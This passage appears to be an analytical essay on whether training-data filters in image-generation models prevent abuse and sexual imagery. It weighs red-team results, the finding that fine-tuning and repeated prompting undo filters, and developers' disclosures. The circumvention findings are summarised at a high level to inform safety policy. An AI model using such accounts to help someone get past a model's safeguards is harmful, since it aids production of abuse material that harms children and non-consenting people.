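A company that runs its model on its own servers can combine all these measures and change them later. If someone finds a way around the checks, the company can fix them the same day and ban the person. It can also offer different settings to different users. *Safe Latent Diffusion* gives the example of a professional artist and a four-year-old child, who need quite different limits. For such a company, the case for a very strict training-data filter is fairly weak, because the filter is only one of several defences and the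 hardest to adjust.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them, and the only safeguards that stay with the model are training-data filtering and weight editing. That makes both more valuable, though further training can undo them. Creţu and colleagues suggest that restoring a removed ability in a public model should take about as much effort as training from scratch. For hosted models, producing a forbidden picture should take a very large number of attempts.

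The filters the researchers tested met neither standard. They used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse material. After filtering, it took at most 12 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of getting such a picture, and further training largely removed that obstacle. The researchers conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to hosted models and none to public ones.

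Better detection wouldn't stop people from teaching a model what the filter had removed. Researchers imitated a perfect filter by testing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's release. The model couldn't draw the character from any description they tried. After a little extra training, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures.

"No protection" is too strong if it refers to everyone who might misuse a public model. Many people never retrain a model, and some see nudity they didn't ask for. The results for version 2.0 on the country prompts suggest that filtering helps prevent such accidents. It probably does much less to stop committed offenders, who can share customised models with each other.

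Black Forest Labs offers the most detailed defence of safety filtering in models with public weights. It hired a testing company, Cinder, to try about 3,800 prompts and image edits aimed at producing child abuse images or sexual images of people without their consent, and human reviewers judged the results. The five FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many failures as other popular open models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

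The same results suggest that data filtering wasn't enough on its own. Safety training after the main training reduced failures by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions of the models, which had presumably learned from the same filtered data. The company doesn't say how many failures an unfiltered version would have had.

Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it did not measure how well these protections survive retraining, but it expects them to raise the skill, data and computing power that an offender needs. This is plausible, though the Pokémon experiment suggests that the extra effort may be small. The company also cites the models' high overall rankings as evidence that safety measures didn't reduce performance, but an overall ranking could easily miss a loss confined to a few poses.

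### What developers say about their filters

The IWF (2025) announced that Black Forest Labs gained access to the charity's tools when it joined in March 2025. In February 2026, the company wrote that it removes nude and pornographic images. *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), which the company revised in June, is less specific, mentioning only filtering for "harmful and illegal content".

European law requires the company to publish a summary of FLUX 3's training data. *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated August, states that the model learned from more than a billion images and describes the image data as "safety-filtered". It doesn't mention nudity, so readers can't tell whether the February policy still applies. The summary also lists pictures generated by FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 among the training data. If filtering made those models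 worse at drawing certain poses, FLUX 3 could have learned some of the same weaknesses from their pictures.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it removes child sexual abuse and exploitation material from training data so that its models don't develop the ability to produce it. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, adds that safety classifiers "help prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content", but its only example is sexual content involving a minor. OpenAI disclosed much more in 2022 about how it filtered sexual images for DALL·E 2. The newer card doesn't say whether the company still removes lawful adult nudity.

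Runway says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it doesn't train on sexual content involving minors or adults. In *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI promises to separate depictions of children from adult sexual content. Thorn collects such statements but doesn't audit them. None of the statements gives a cut-off, the share of images removed or the number of harmless images among them, so outsiders can't do the break-even calculation for any current model.

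### Where the sides disagree

Child-safety groups don't all want the same filter. Thorn asks developers to separate sexual images of adults from images of children, which they can do without discarding every nude. NCOSE, an American group that campaigns against pornography, called in a letter to OpenAI for training data free of all sexually explicit material, including pornography with adults (NCOSE, 2024). It argues that models trained on such material normalise exploitation, and better separation of adults and children would not address that concern.

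The public seems to favour safeguards. In a poll for the IWF, 82 percent of British adults thought the government should make sure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. That is support for a goal, though, and developers can't use it to decide where to set a filter's threshold.

Artists and other users who object to filtering have a good case when a filter removes lawful pictures by mistake, because those removals protect nobody. Their case is weaker when they want pornography restored to a public model's training data to improve how it draws hands, since pictures of clothed people might work as well. But some users want to make nudes for their own sake, which is a lawful and very old part of art, and better anatomy in clothed figures wouldn't make up for losing that ability. *Safe Latent Diffusion* takes the worry about censorship seriously and urges anyone who uses its method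 to state openly what they suppress.

Developers can reply that they can't legally test how close a model comes to producing abuse images, and can't withdraw a public model if they guess wrong. That justifies some caution but not secrecy about what the filters remove, since publishing how many harmless images of swimmers and dancers a company discards wouldn't help an offender.

Researchers who doubt that filtering works have shown that it is easy to undo, but their evidence doesn't cover every filter. Creţu and colleagues removed images of children, while most companies remove sexual images. The Pokémon result probably applies to both, because it concerns retraining in general. The result about 12 prompts may not, since a filter for explicit images could leave fewer or more examples behind. A developer that removes nudity from a public model therefore has some reason to expect fewer accidents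 and less casual misuse, but little reason to expect the filter to stop someone willing to retrain the model.
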